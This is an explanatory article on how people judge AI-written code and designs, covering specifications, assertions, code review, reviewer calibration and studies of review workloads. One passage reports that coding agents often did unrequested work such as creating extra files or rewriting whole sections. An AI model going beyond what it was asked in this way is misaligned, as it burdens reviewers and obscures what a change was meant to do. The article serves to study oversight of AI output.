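# Judging AI-Generated Code and Designs: What It Takes, Who Can Do It, and How It Is Taught and Measured

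## What judging machine-made code and designs involves

Judging machine-made work means deciding whether something an AI system has produced (a program, a page layout, a machine part, an advertisement) is good enough to use. Engineers and designers judged one another's work long before AI systems produced any, and most of the vocabulary comes from that practice. But judging now takes up far more of the job. Someone who asks an AI system for a program may write no code and spend the time deciding whether to accept the result. Evaluation skill is the ability to tell good machine-made work from bad and to know how confident to be in that judgment. Knowing this matters in practice because a reviewer who recognizes that a piece of work is beyond her ability to judge can ask for help.

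### From a prompt to a merged change

Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can sign in, see which courts are free and book one for an hour. Someone describes the page in a prompt to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language. The agent creates a set of files. Some draw the page, and others store the bookings or handle passwords. The agent usually also writes tests, short programs that run the main program and compare what happens with what should happen. A test does this with an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. For example, one assertion might check that no court has two bookings for the same hour. The agent runs the tests, changes the code where they fail, and runs them again.

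Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. The pull request shows line by line what the change adds and removes, in a display called a diff. In code review, someone reads the proposed change and accepts it, rejects it, or sends it back with comments. If the reviewer accepts it, she or a colleague merges it into the version that everyone else builds on and that the club's members eventually use.

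She needs to compare the code with a specification, which states what the program or design must do, in prose, examples or formal conditions. The tennis club's specification is one sentence long. It doesn't say whether members can cancel, or who gets the hour when two people want the same one. The agent's code will handle both cases in some way, and the reviewer may be the first person to notice that the specification didn't cover them.

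Vibe coding, a term that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means building software by prompting and watching how the program behaves, without reading its code. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which self-described vibe coders thought aloud as they worked. These programmers did look at the code, though mostly by scanning it quickly. They repeatedly set a goal, prompted the model, reviewed the code, accepted or rejected it, tried the application, noted what was wrong, and then refined the prompt or edited the code by hand. They used tools from early 2025, with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and later agents do more of these steps unaided.

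### From a brief to a chosen design

Design generators often return a set of options. Suppose an engineer needs a bracket to hold a small motor. She writes a brief that specifies the load, the position of the bolt holes, the material, the maximum weight and the machine that will cut the part. A generator produces forty brackets. She discards those that violate the brief, compares the rest, picks one and refines it, perhaps by thickening a wall or asking for twenty more variants. A graphic designer can follow the same steps for a poster, but much of the brief concerns taste and audience, which calculation can't settle.

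The sets can be much larger than forty. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, wrote that Google's marketing teams used the company's models to generate thousands of variations of its creative assets for one product launch, work that would once have taken weeks. He credits AI with a 70% faster turnaround and a 20% increase in conversions (the share of viewers who take the action an advertisement promotes). He doesn't explain how the teams chose among the variations, and nobody can look carefully at thousands of advertisements.

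### What the judge has to find out

Judging a booking page or a bracket means answering four questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

The first question is whether the result does what the person asked. People accept results that only come close. Sarkar and Drosos describe a programmer building an exchange-rate application who asked for historical rates and had a range of dates in mind. The tool returned a picker for a single date, which he found satisfactory. Later he explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched a single date. He attributed this to the choice he had accepted earlier.

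Judging a result also involves noticing what it needs but lacks. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Another programmer in the same videos, who was building a site to help international students apply for jobs, had to notice that the page had no login button. A third discovered that his chat application needed a stop button only when he tried to use it.

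The judge also has to check what the new work breaks. A change to the booking page might slow down the club's membership list, and a stiffer bracket might pass vibration on to the part behind it. A problem can also appear in one place and have its cause in another. One programmer whom Sarkar and Drosos watched got an error from newly generated code and traced it to an old bug that the new code had exposed.

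The last thing to judge is whether people can work with the result. Other engineers must be able to maintain the code, a workshop must be able to make the bracket, and members must be able to find the booking button. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, sets two conditions for good code: it works, and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Anthropic, which is judging its own product, reports no consensus among its staff on how well Claude's code meets the second condition, though many of them thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the middle of 2026.

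How thoroughly a reviewer should pursue each question depends on three things, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026): what happens when the code fails, how long it will stay in use, and how many people have to understand it. A weekend project for a dozen friends and a ten-year-old business system need very different amounts of reading, and Osmani thinks much of the current advice comes from people in one situation telling people in the other what to do.

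All of this concerns judging a single item against a standard. Choosing among several is different because the selector (whatever picks one candidate from several: a person, a test suite, a measurement or a model) only has to rank them, and comparing them side by side often reveals differences that nobody would notice in one alone. But the top-ranked candidate may not be any good. The lightest of forty brackets may still snap, so a careful selector keeps "none of these" as an option. A language model that does the scoring or choosing in place of a person is called a model judge. Anthropic's own figures for how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks come from a model judge, another Claude that decides whether each session succeeded.

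### Counting a judge's mistakes

When a judge accepts or rejects items, a miss is a faulty item the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a sound item the judge rejects. The base rate is the share of items that are faulty before anyone judges them. If a reviewer looks at 100 pull requests and 20 are faulty, the base rate is 20%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 6 (misses) | 14 | 20 |
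| Sound | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

She gets 86 of the 100 right, but a reviewer who accepted everything unread would get 80. It is more useful to know that she misses 30% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

If the coding agent improves so that only 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and the reviewer stays as good as before, she catches 7, misses 3 and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones. More than half of her rejections (9 of 16) are now mistakes, and her colleagues may well start to ignore her. If a bad agent made 50 faulty changes in 100, she would accept 60, and 15 of those would be faulty. So how often a reviewer's verdicts prove right means little without the base rate (the share of changes that are faulty), which shifts with every new model.

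Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. If the reviewer in the table felt 95% sure of 60 of her decisions and was well calibrated, about 57 of those would be correct. If only 51 were, she was overconfident. Since she made 86 correct decisions in all, she would also have been right on 35 of the 40 she felt unsure about, a slightly higher rate. Her confidence would then not help her decide which changes deserve a second look.

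All these counts require knowing which items are faulty. In everyday work nobody knows this, at least not until something fails. Experimenters therefore often use seeded faults, defects they put into an item on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds them.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than making

You can see at a glance that a button covers the text beneath it, but it takes much longer to write the layout rules that put the button in the right place on every screen. One of the people in Sarkar and Drosos's videos wanted an animated diagram because he felt unable to make it himself. He had no trouble judging it, since everything that mattered to him was on the screen. The first version met his requirements but was "not very pretty", and the arrows needed work. He stopped when he thought it was about 80% of the way there.

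The booking page can also contain a different kind of fault. When a member presses the button, the program first checks whether the court is free and then writes the booking. If two members press it within a few thousandths of a second of each other, both checks can return "free" before either booking reaches the database, and the court is booked twice. Tests that make one booking at a time will pass every time, including the one with the sensible assertion about double bookings. Suppose that in real traffic the clash affects one booking in 10,000. A tester who makes 100 bookings under the same traffic then has about a 99% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), and she would need to make roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

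A programmer who knows about this sort of clash can look for the safeguard in the code, often a database rule that forbids two bookings for the same court and hour, and may see within a minute that it is missing. The difficulty of checking depends partly on the fault and partly on what the checker knows to look for. It also depends on scale. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs (the long computations that produce AI models). The trigger was one obscure debugging setting. Claude found the setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

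### How much code this concerns

By the companies' own figures for 2026, AI writes most of their new code. Pichai said in April that AI generated 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all of it. Anthropic said that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The Russian internet company Yandex's figure for November was 90% of new lines, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

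Companies report these numbers themselves, and they count different things. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude, while its leaders' figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* (Thubron) collects claims from a dozen or so firms, including Airbnb at 60% and the financial company Chime at 84%, and warns that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to any work that AI assisted. An outside study, published in *Science* in January and cited by Fortune (2026), arrived at a much lower figure, finding that AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study covers a much wider population than a few AI-minded companies, and its data are older than the spring figures. Whatever the share, people or machines have to judge all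 this code, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that code review became a bottleneck once coding agents arrived.

### Three claims about who, or what, should judge

One claim is that judging a thing takes the knowledge needed to build it. Sarkar and Drosos come close to this when they conclude that vibe coding still requires programming expertise, but for other tasks, such as evaluating code quickly and deciding when to take over by hand. Some Anthropic employees worry that they are losing the deeper skills needed for both writing and critiquing code. The double-booking fault fits the claim well, but the animated diagram does not. The videos cannot show whether the claim is true, because everyone in them already had some programming expertise.

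A second claim is that judging is a separate supervisory skill that people can learn. *In programming education, AI does not remove the need for expertise* (Zaghloul, 2026) distinguishes supervisory skill, the ability to evaluate and debug AI output, from programming competence, prompting and tool use. Zaghloul, a lecturer in business analytics at the University of Bristol, expects some jobs to need experts who build and others to need people who supervise. She also says that both groups need subject knowledge, so her version is compatible with a mild form of the first claim. The two claims differ on how much knowledge is enough and whether practice at judging can replace practice at building. If it can, students trained mainly to find faults should eventually judge as well as people who have built such systems for years.

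The third claim is that tests and models will make human judgement largely unnecessary. Justin McCarthy, chief technology officer of the security software company StrongDM, makes it most boldly. His *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) describes a system in which specifications and scenarios drive agents that write code and test it until it converges, under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, places it at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, the writer Dan Shapiro's term, which refers to factories where robots work with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises an objection that applies however good the code is. It argues that such a system upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

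Most firms have not gone that far. In a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by the industry publication LeadDev, reported by Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, though 47% said that their companies also have agents check code which the same systems wrote. According to Anthropic, its automated reviewer, run over past changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. Human engineers had missed all of those, but the automated reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

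The programmer William Martin holds a more moderate version of the third claim. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he has stopped reading code and relies on tests, automatic rules and reviews by several different models, though he concedes that this is not yet safe. He still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program himself, because several models can all reach the same wrong result when the specification is wrong. He has not worked out how to keep the requirements accurate at that speed, and he expects this to be the next bottleneck.

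## Deciding what counts as correct before looking at the result

The tennis club's one-sentence request is too vague to check a program against. Engineers make a request like this specific by writing acceptance criteria, which are conditions a result must meet before anyone accepts it. A criterion should be definite enough that two people looking at the same page would agree on whether it holds. For example, an engineer could replace "Cancelling should be easy" with "A member can cancel until two hours before the start, and the hour then shows as free."

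The next step is to write examples, each pairing an input with the output it should produce. If court 2 is booked from 18:00 to 19:00 and somebody asks for 18:30, the page should refuse the request. The most useful examples are often edge cases, which are inputs at the limit of what a rule covers. Someone who tries to write the expected output for a member cancelling exactly two hours before the start will find that the criterion leaves the result undecided, and can decide it before the coding agent does.

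An example covers one input, while an assertion such as "after every booking, no court has overlapping bookings" can cover all of them. Both need a test oracle, the source of the right answer that a test compares with the program's answer. A computer can generate thousands of inputs for the booking page in a second, but a person usually has to decide what the correct output is.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. A typical model writes code for the first reading, with no clarifying question. The paper specifies the second reading with a postcondition, an assertion about what a function returns. This postcondition requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every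 number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

An assertion can be wrong because it raises an error on a correct output, or because it is incomplete and lets an incorrect one through. Lahiri checks for incompleteness by making a correct output wrong and seeing whether the assertion then fails.

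### Why the criteria should come first

People who haven't decided what counts as correct can easily take their criteria from the result in front of them. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked programmers about a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. When the screen showed a test with the answer 0, everyone agreed with it. When other participants saw the same list with the answer left blank, half of them wrote 3. Some of the people who agreed with 0 would presumably have written 3 as well, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a test that proposed 3, though they didn't try showing one. On another task everyone rejected two tests with wrong answers, so people don't accept every test they see. The responses to the blank version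 also show that people can choose a wrong answer when they decide before seeing one.

Omissions are harder to notice, because a judge needs some reason to think of what isn't there. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers extend a website for managing academic conferences. Each did one task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which drafts a plan for approval, and one with Aporia, a research tool that asks design questions first. Afterwards they filled in a form from memory, describing who could see or do what in the program they had just built. Seven voiced doubts about their Claude Code designs only while filling in the form. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." When asked what had made them notice a decision while using Claude Code, the programmers mostly named their own knowledge or experience,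 which not every judge has.

The order matters for models too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), which studies models that write specifications for existing code, labels a specification "misled" if it follows a fault in the code and so passes verification. It proposes having the model work out the expected conditions from the requirement alone before using the code. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that models wrote better programs on three benchmarks when they first turned the request into a requirements document, and better still after a round of clarification.

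### The proposal to review specifications in place of code

Writing criteria by hand is slow, and models can now draft them. This has led to a proposal that people review a short specification and machines check the long program against it. Lahiri supports this because AI generates code faster than people can review it. Engineers make the same argument. In *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, Aviator, a company that sells developer tools, proposes that people review plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line diffs. In Aviator's *What if Code Review Happened Before the Code was Written?*, a team agreed on 14 acceptance criteria with 65 checkable items for a single feature.

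A common objection to having an agent write both the code and the tests is that someone still has to check the tests. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* answers that people should define the verification steps before the code is written. That helps only if they can tell a good specification from a bad one, and even a short specification can be hard to judge.

Take a function that receives a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A model wrote an assertion about the function's answer. With the variables renamed, it reads:

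```
assert (not answer) or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
    for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

In English, the assertion means that either the answer is False or some pair of numbers in the list is closer together than the threshold. The condition `x != y` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself.

For the list [1.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True because the two numbers are 0 apart. But `x` and `y` stand for the numbers themselves, so `x != y` excludes every pair of equal numbers. No pairs remain, `any` returns False, and the assertion raises an error on a right answer. The assertion should have compared positions in the list, so that the two 1.0s counted as different items. An agent that kept changing the program until this assertion passed could turn a correct function into a faulty one.

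The assertion is also incomplete. If the function returns False, `not answer` is true and Python never looks at the numbers. A program that always returned False would pass every time. This version repairs both faults:

```
assert answer == any(abs(x - y) < threshold
    for p, x in enumerate(numbers)
    for q, y in enumerate(numbers) if p < q)
```

### How well programmers judge assertions

The example comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), which tested the assumption behind the proposal on 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant judged ten items, each made up of a short function, its description in English and a postcondition. Participants were told to assume that the function was right and say whether the postcondition described its behavior correctly. They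 also rated how completely it did so and how confident they were.

The researchers used 26 functions from HumanEval, a public set of short programming problems, and gave each function one correct and one incorrect postcondition. Each postcondition appeared in five versions. One had no comment, and the other four had an English comment that matched the postcondition exactly, was stricter, was looser, or was stricter in some ways and looser in others. This made ten conditions and 260 items.

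| Postcondition | Judged correctly | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants missed 51% of the faulty postconditions, about what random guessing would miss, and wrongly flagged 26% of the sound ones. Some of the gap between these two rates may reflect a general tendency to answer "correct", which signal-detection analysis can separate from the ability to tell faulty postconditions from sound ones. The time they took suggests that finding a fault takes effort and that people who miss one tend to stop early.

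Participants' confidence didn't predict their accuracy. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not the participant was right. Programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions and use of language models didn't predict accuracy either.

Results varied widely between functions. For one that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, 92% of participants recognized the correct postcondition, but only 10% caught the incorrect one. For the function about close numbers, the figures were 77% and 18%. The pattern reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% caught the incorrect postcondition and only 18% accepted the correct one. A uniform habit of saying yes therefore doesn't explain why people accept bad assertions.

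Kaufman and colleagues predicted in advance that comments would help, but they found no significant gain from having one, even an exact one. The odds of a correct judgment were about 42% lower with comments that left out a condition than with exact comments. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, a comparison the researchers treat as anecdotal. Confidence still rose, from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one. One incomplete comment correctly described the result as sorted and containing elements present in both lists, but omitted the postcondition's requirement that each element appear only once.

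To find out how people reach these judgments, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five functions each, always with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English first and then looked for the same thing in the code. The programmers often compared the description with the postcondition clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing. For example, one participant saw at once that a postcondition didn't require its inputs to be whole numbers. This comparison works less well when every clause has a counterpart but one is subtly wrong, like `x != y`.

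Other participants traced the logic, tried an example that should pass, tried one that should fail, or went by intuition. Intuition played a part in 12 judgments, including 7 of the study's 11 wrong ones. When people thought a postcondition was faulty, they used a failing example in 18 of 29 cases, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and wanted to confirm it. It seems better to try such examples before suspecting a fault. A list with two equal numbers exposes the fault above in seconds, but people who wait until they are suspicious may never try one.

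The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and the functions were short enough to fit in an online survey. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on longer code but haven't tested this.

### What this means for the proposal

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a specification is easy to judge because it is short. It doesn't show that people should go back to reading code. Nobody in it reviewed a faulty program, so we can't tell from it whether people judge code or specifications better.

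Newer models write better specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 among other models, the generated conditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs. The system tested each attempt and tried again when the tests failed. The task looks harder in other settings, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still calls it a formidable challenge.

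Better specifications don't necessarily make human review more useful. Suppose 36 of 1,000 specifications are faulty, roughly the share in the 110 programs, and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment. They would catch about 18 faulty specifications, miss 18 and reject about 252 sound ones, so 93% of their rejections would be mistakes. Real reviewers would probably learn to reject fewer specifications, and would then miss more of the faulty ones.

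Specifications can also be incomplete, and experts overlook this too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had labeled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but an empty list meets both conditions whatever the inputs are. The correct postcondition for the same task in the Kaufman experiment has the same flaw. The 92% who called it correct were right, because it never rejects a right answer, but it would also accept a program that always returned an empty list.

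Slower and more structured review does find errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author with experience in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, used a fixed rubric to compare 300 reference problems with their descriptions. The reviewer could record an error only with a test case that exposed it. The project confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 through this review and one through a proof, even though these were problems that others would be measured against. Nobody knows how many errors remain, so we can't tell what share the review caught.

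### Confirming a specification through examples

Since people struggle with general statements, several groups have tried asking them about particular cases. The programmers in the Fakhoury study used a system called TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs and tests, then looks for a test that some candidates pass and others fail. The best test splits the candidates evenly, because either answer from the user then eliminates half of them.

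Fifteen programmers, most of them PhD students, each did three tasks. In each task they saw five programs, one correct and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and had to pick the correct one or say that none was correct. With the five programs alone, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first marked two tests as right or wrong, and TiCoder removed the programs that disagreed with their answers, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than 40%. Part of the gain came from having only three or four programs left to inspect, because the researchers had chosen tests that would remove at least one.

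*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to rules about the order of events. Suppose a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the user's answers so far, picks two, and constructs a sequence that one allows and the other forbids, such as "pick up, pick up, deliver". The user rejects it, and the learner removes every rule that allows it. Across 36 target rules, the learner needed on average fewer than seven such questions beyond ten initial examples, although there could be millions of candidate rules. But a program that knew the right rule answered the questions. A person who got one answer wrong would eliminate the right rule, and TiCoder has the same weakness.

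Aporia's questions are in ordinary language. One question for the conference site was whether authors should be prevented from seeing who reviewed their papers. The programmer answers yes or no and can add a comment, and Aporia turns each decision into a set of tests. Both tools in that study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they differed in how they worked with the programmer. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules that participants described contradicted what their code did, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. In one contradiction, a participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper couldn't see any of it, but the code didn't check who could access the PDF, so any of them could open it. Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia's questions raised points they hadn't considered.

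Participants rated the test suites less useful than the list of their decisions, at 3.3 versus 4.4 out of 5.

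## Reading the code, alone and with a model's comments

Once someone has decided what counts as correct, the oldest way to check whether the code meets that standard is to read it. An experienced reviewer works through a series of questions about a pull request rather than just reading it from top to bottom, because many faults appear only when she compares one line with another or with something outside the change.

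Suppose the coding agent has added cancellations to the tennis club's booking page. Its pull request contains three passing tests and this function:

```
def cancel_booking(booking_id, member, now):
    """Cancel a booking and free the court."""
    booking = db.find_booking(booking_id)
    if booking is None:
        raise NotFound("There is no such booking.")
    if booking.start - now < timedelta(hours=2):
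        raise TooLate("You can cancel until two hours before.")
    db.delete_booking(booking_id)
    send_email(member, f"You have cancelled court {booking.court}.")
```

The function looks up the booking and refuses to cancel one that doesn't exist or that starts in less than two hours. Otherwise it deletes the booking and emails the member. The names are clear and the error messages would help a puzzled member, but the function contains a serious fault.

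### Seven questions about one change

The reviewer reads the request before the code, so that the code doesn't shape her idea of what the club wanted. The criterion was that a member can cancel until two hours before the start, and that the hour then shows as free. The function does both. The criterion left open whether a member can cancel exactly two hours ahead. The function allows it, because it rejects a cancellation only when less than two hours remain. Whether the club would want that depends on its players, so even a good programmer can't tell without knowing the club.

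Next she looks at structure, meaning how the change fits the system around it. She checks whether another function already deletes bookings, perhaps one that the club secretary uses, and whether the new one belongs in the file where the agent put it. The diff shows only what changed, so she has to know the code base or be patient enough to search it.

She then picks out the risky parts, because she can't read everything with equal care. Lines that delete data, move money, handle passwords or run at the same time as other code need the slowest reading. Reviewers learn to recognize these lines mostly by seeing earlier systems fail. Here the risky line is `db.delete_booking`, since nobody can get the booking back.

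She follows the data around that line, asking where each value came from and who could have changed it. `now` comes from the server's clock. `member` comes from the login, which the server has checked. `booking_id` comes from the member's browser, and anyone who knows how web pages send requests can replace 318 with 319. The function finds whichever booking has that number and deletes it. No line checks that the booking belongs to the member who is asking, so any member can cancel any other member's court. The owner won't hear about it, because the email goes to the person who cancelled.

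Every line is right on its own, which is why the function reads so well. A reader who wonders whether it takes account of the member will find `member` in the first line and again in the last. To see the fault, she has to know that a browser can send any number it likes. The repair is one condition:

```
    if booking is None or booking.member_id != member.id:
```

Someone who tries another member's booking number now gets the same error message as for a number that doesn't exist, so they can't use the messages to find out which bookings are real.

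To check the error handling, she asks what the code has already done if each line fails. If the mail server is down, `send_email` raises an error after the code has removed the booking. The member sees a failure message for a cancellation that worked, tries again, and learns that there is no such booking. Spotting this smaller fault takes some experience of which operations fail in practice.

She reads the agent's tests as a list of the situations they cover. In one, a member cancels in time. In another, the member cancels too late, and in the third, the number given matches no booking. All three involve only one member. Noticing that takes a habit of imagining people who do things the designer didn't have in mind.

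Finally, she asks what is missing. Functions that change data normally check who is allowed to change it, and a reviewer who has seen dozens of them may notice that this one lacks the check before she traces any values. She might also expect a record of who cancelled, or a message to members waiting for a court. The diff doesn't show what was left out, so she relies on her memory of similar systems.

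Two of these questions reveal the missing check. Asking what is absent is quick but works only for a reader who already expects the check. Following the data takes longer, but it would lead a careful reader to the fault even if she had never seen one like it.

### What experienced developers correct

In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, Böckeler (2025) listed the errors she had to correct while using the coding agents in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, almost always on existing code. She works at the software consultancy Thoughtworks and has more than 20 years of programming experience. She grouped the errors by how far the damage would have spread if she had let them through.

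Some of the errors would have wasted only her own time. An agent attributed a failing build to a processor setting and began changing it, but the build was failing because it copied in packages compiled for a different kind of processor. She had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent. Other errors would have slowed her colleagues within the same few weeks. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without finding out why the build needed so much. It also set up two commands to start an application when one would have been enough.

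The most far-reaching errors leave the program working but make it harder to change later. An agent built an interface component that already existed elsewhere in the code, added a parameter for a value the service could already get itself, and wrote tests that repeated other tests. Böckeler thinks her experience mattered most with errors like these, which a team may not discover for weeks or months. Most of them concern how a change fits the existing system, and they don't cause any tests to fail. She thinks catching a misunderstood requirement took attention but no special experience.

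Her evidence is one person's record from early 2025, without a count of how often each error occurred. Newer agents probably make some of these errors less often. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) collected evidence from more people between August and October of that year. They watched 13 developers, each with at least three years of professional experience, work with agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes, and they surveyed 99 others. The developers they watched mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

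Nine of the 13 developers were working in a field they knew, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it, but they watched what the agent did and how the program behaved. Two of them refused extra packages that the agent tried to install, and one used a debugger (a tool that pauses a running program to inspect its values) on code that misbehaved. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and asked the agent to explain the system. The numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that people read code when they know enough to judge it and otherwise watch what it does.

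These developers also kept each piece of work small enough to check. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. Eight of the 13 complained that agents did unrequested work, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. This gives a reviewer more to read and makes it harder to tell what a change was meant to do.

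The survey respondents were mostly enthusiasts, because Huang and colleagues found them through AI projects on GitHub and only 6% of those contacted replied. Even so, they reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time on average. Twenty-three said agents were unsuited to producing code that needs no checking or changes, while five said they were suited to it. None thought agents could replace human expertise or decisions. These results show how careful developers say they are, and partly how they behave when observed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many faults this care caught.

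### Reading code that carries an AI label

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded where reviewers looked. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each and had up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021, when the current coding models didn't exist, and added faults and clumsy passages.

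In two of the four files, a comment credited one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, an invented tool, and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated these labels, so some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw it without one. Any consistent difference in how they read the passage therefore came from the label, not the code.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than a fifth of a second on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Participants fixated for longer on labelled code, except in very short passages, where the label made no meaningful difference. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without the label, the label added around five seconds, or a third. On a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of the jumps didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short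 jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. A reviewer who rereads lines or spends longer working out a condition is arguably more thorough, but her eyes may jump just as far as before. The label also contained a prompt, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the prompt with the code. The researchers didn't score whether anyone found the faults they had added, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time improved the reviews.

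In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said that the label hadn't changed their approach. One engineer with 12 years of experience decided early on that "it's all code". The other 12 participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for untidy code that didn't match the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer's opinion of AI, perhaps formed on models that nobody uses any more, can therefore affect which kind of fault they look for.

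Fourteen participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code, seven read it first as an explanation of what the code was for, and two did both. Treating the prompt as a requirement helps reviewers work out what was intended, and one engineer asked the supposed author whether the mismatch between prompt and code was deliberate. A game developer said he assumes a person who writes strangely complex code had a reason for the effort, but the same complexity just looks strange to him when an AI system wrote it. Reviewers who used to trust that odd code had a reason behind it lose a useful clue when such code takes no effort to produce.

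Labels about people shift attention too. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six small repairs to a Java program, each labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The priority label changed how long the students took but not whether they accepted a repair. They rated high-priority repairs as better code, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The seniority label changed where the students looked but not how well they did. The students reported that neither label influenced them.

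### When changes outnumber reviewers

Unlike working reviewers, who have a queue of code to get through, the people in these experiments had a quiet room and one file at a time. Osmani argues that code review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it, and that this is no longer true now that agents write code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to other businesses. The company gives its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools, and in June 2025 it set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times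 its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

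Almost all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a small, clean change may not need any. But the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so it would be surprising if twice as many changes needed no comment.

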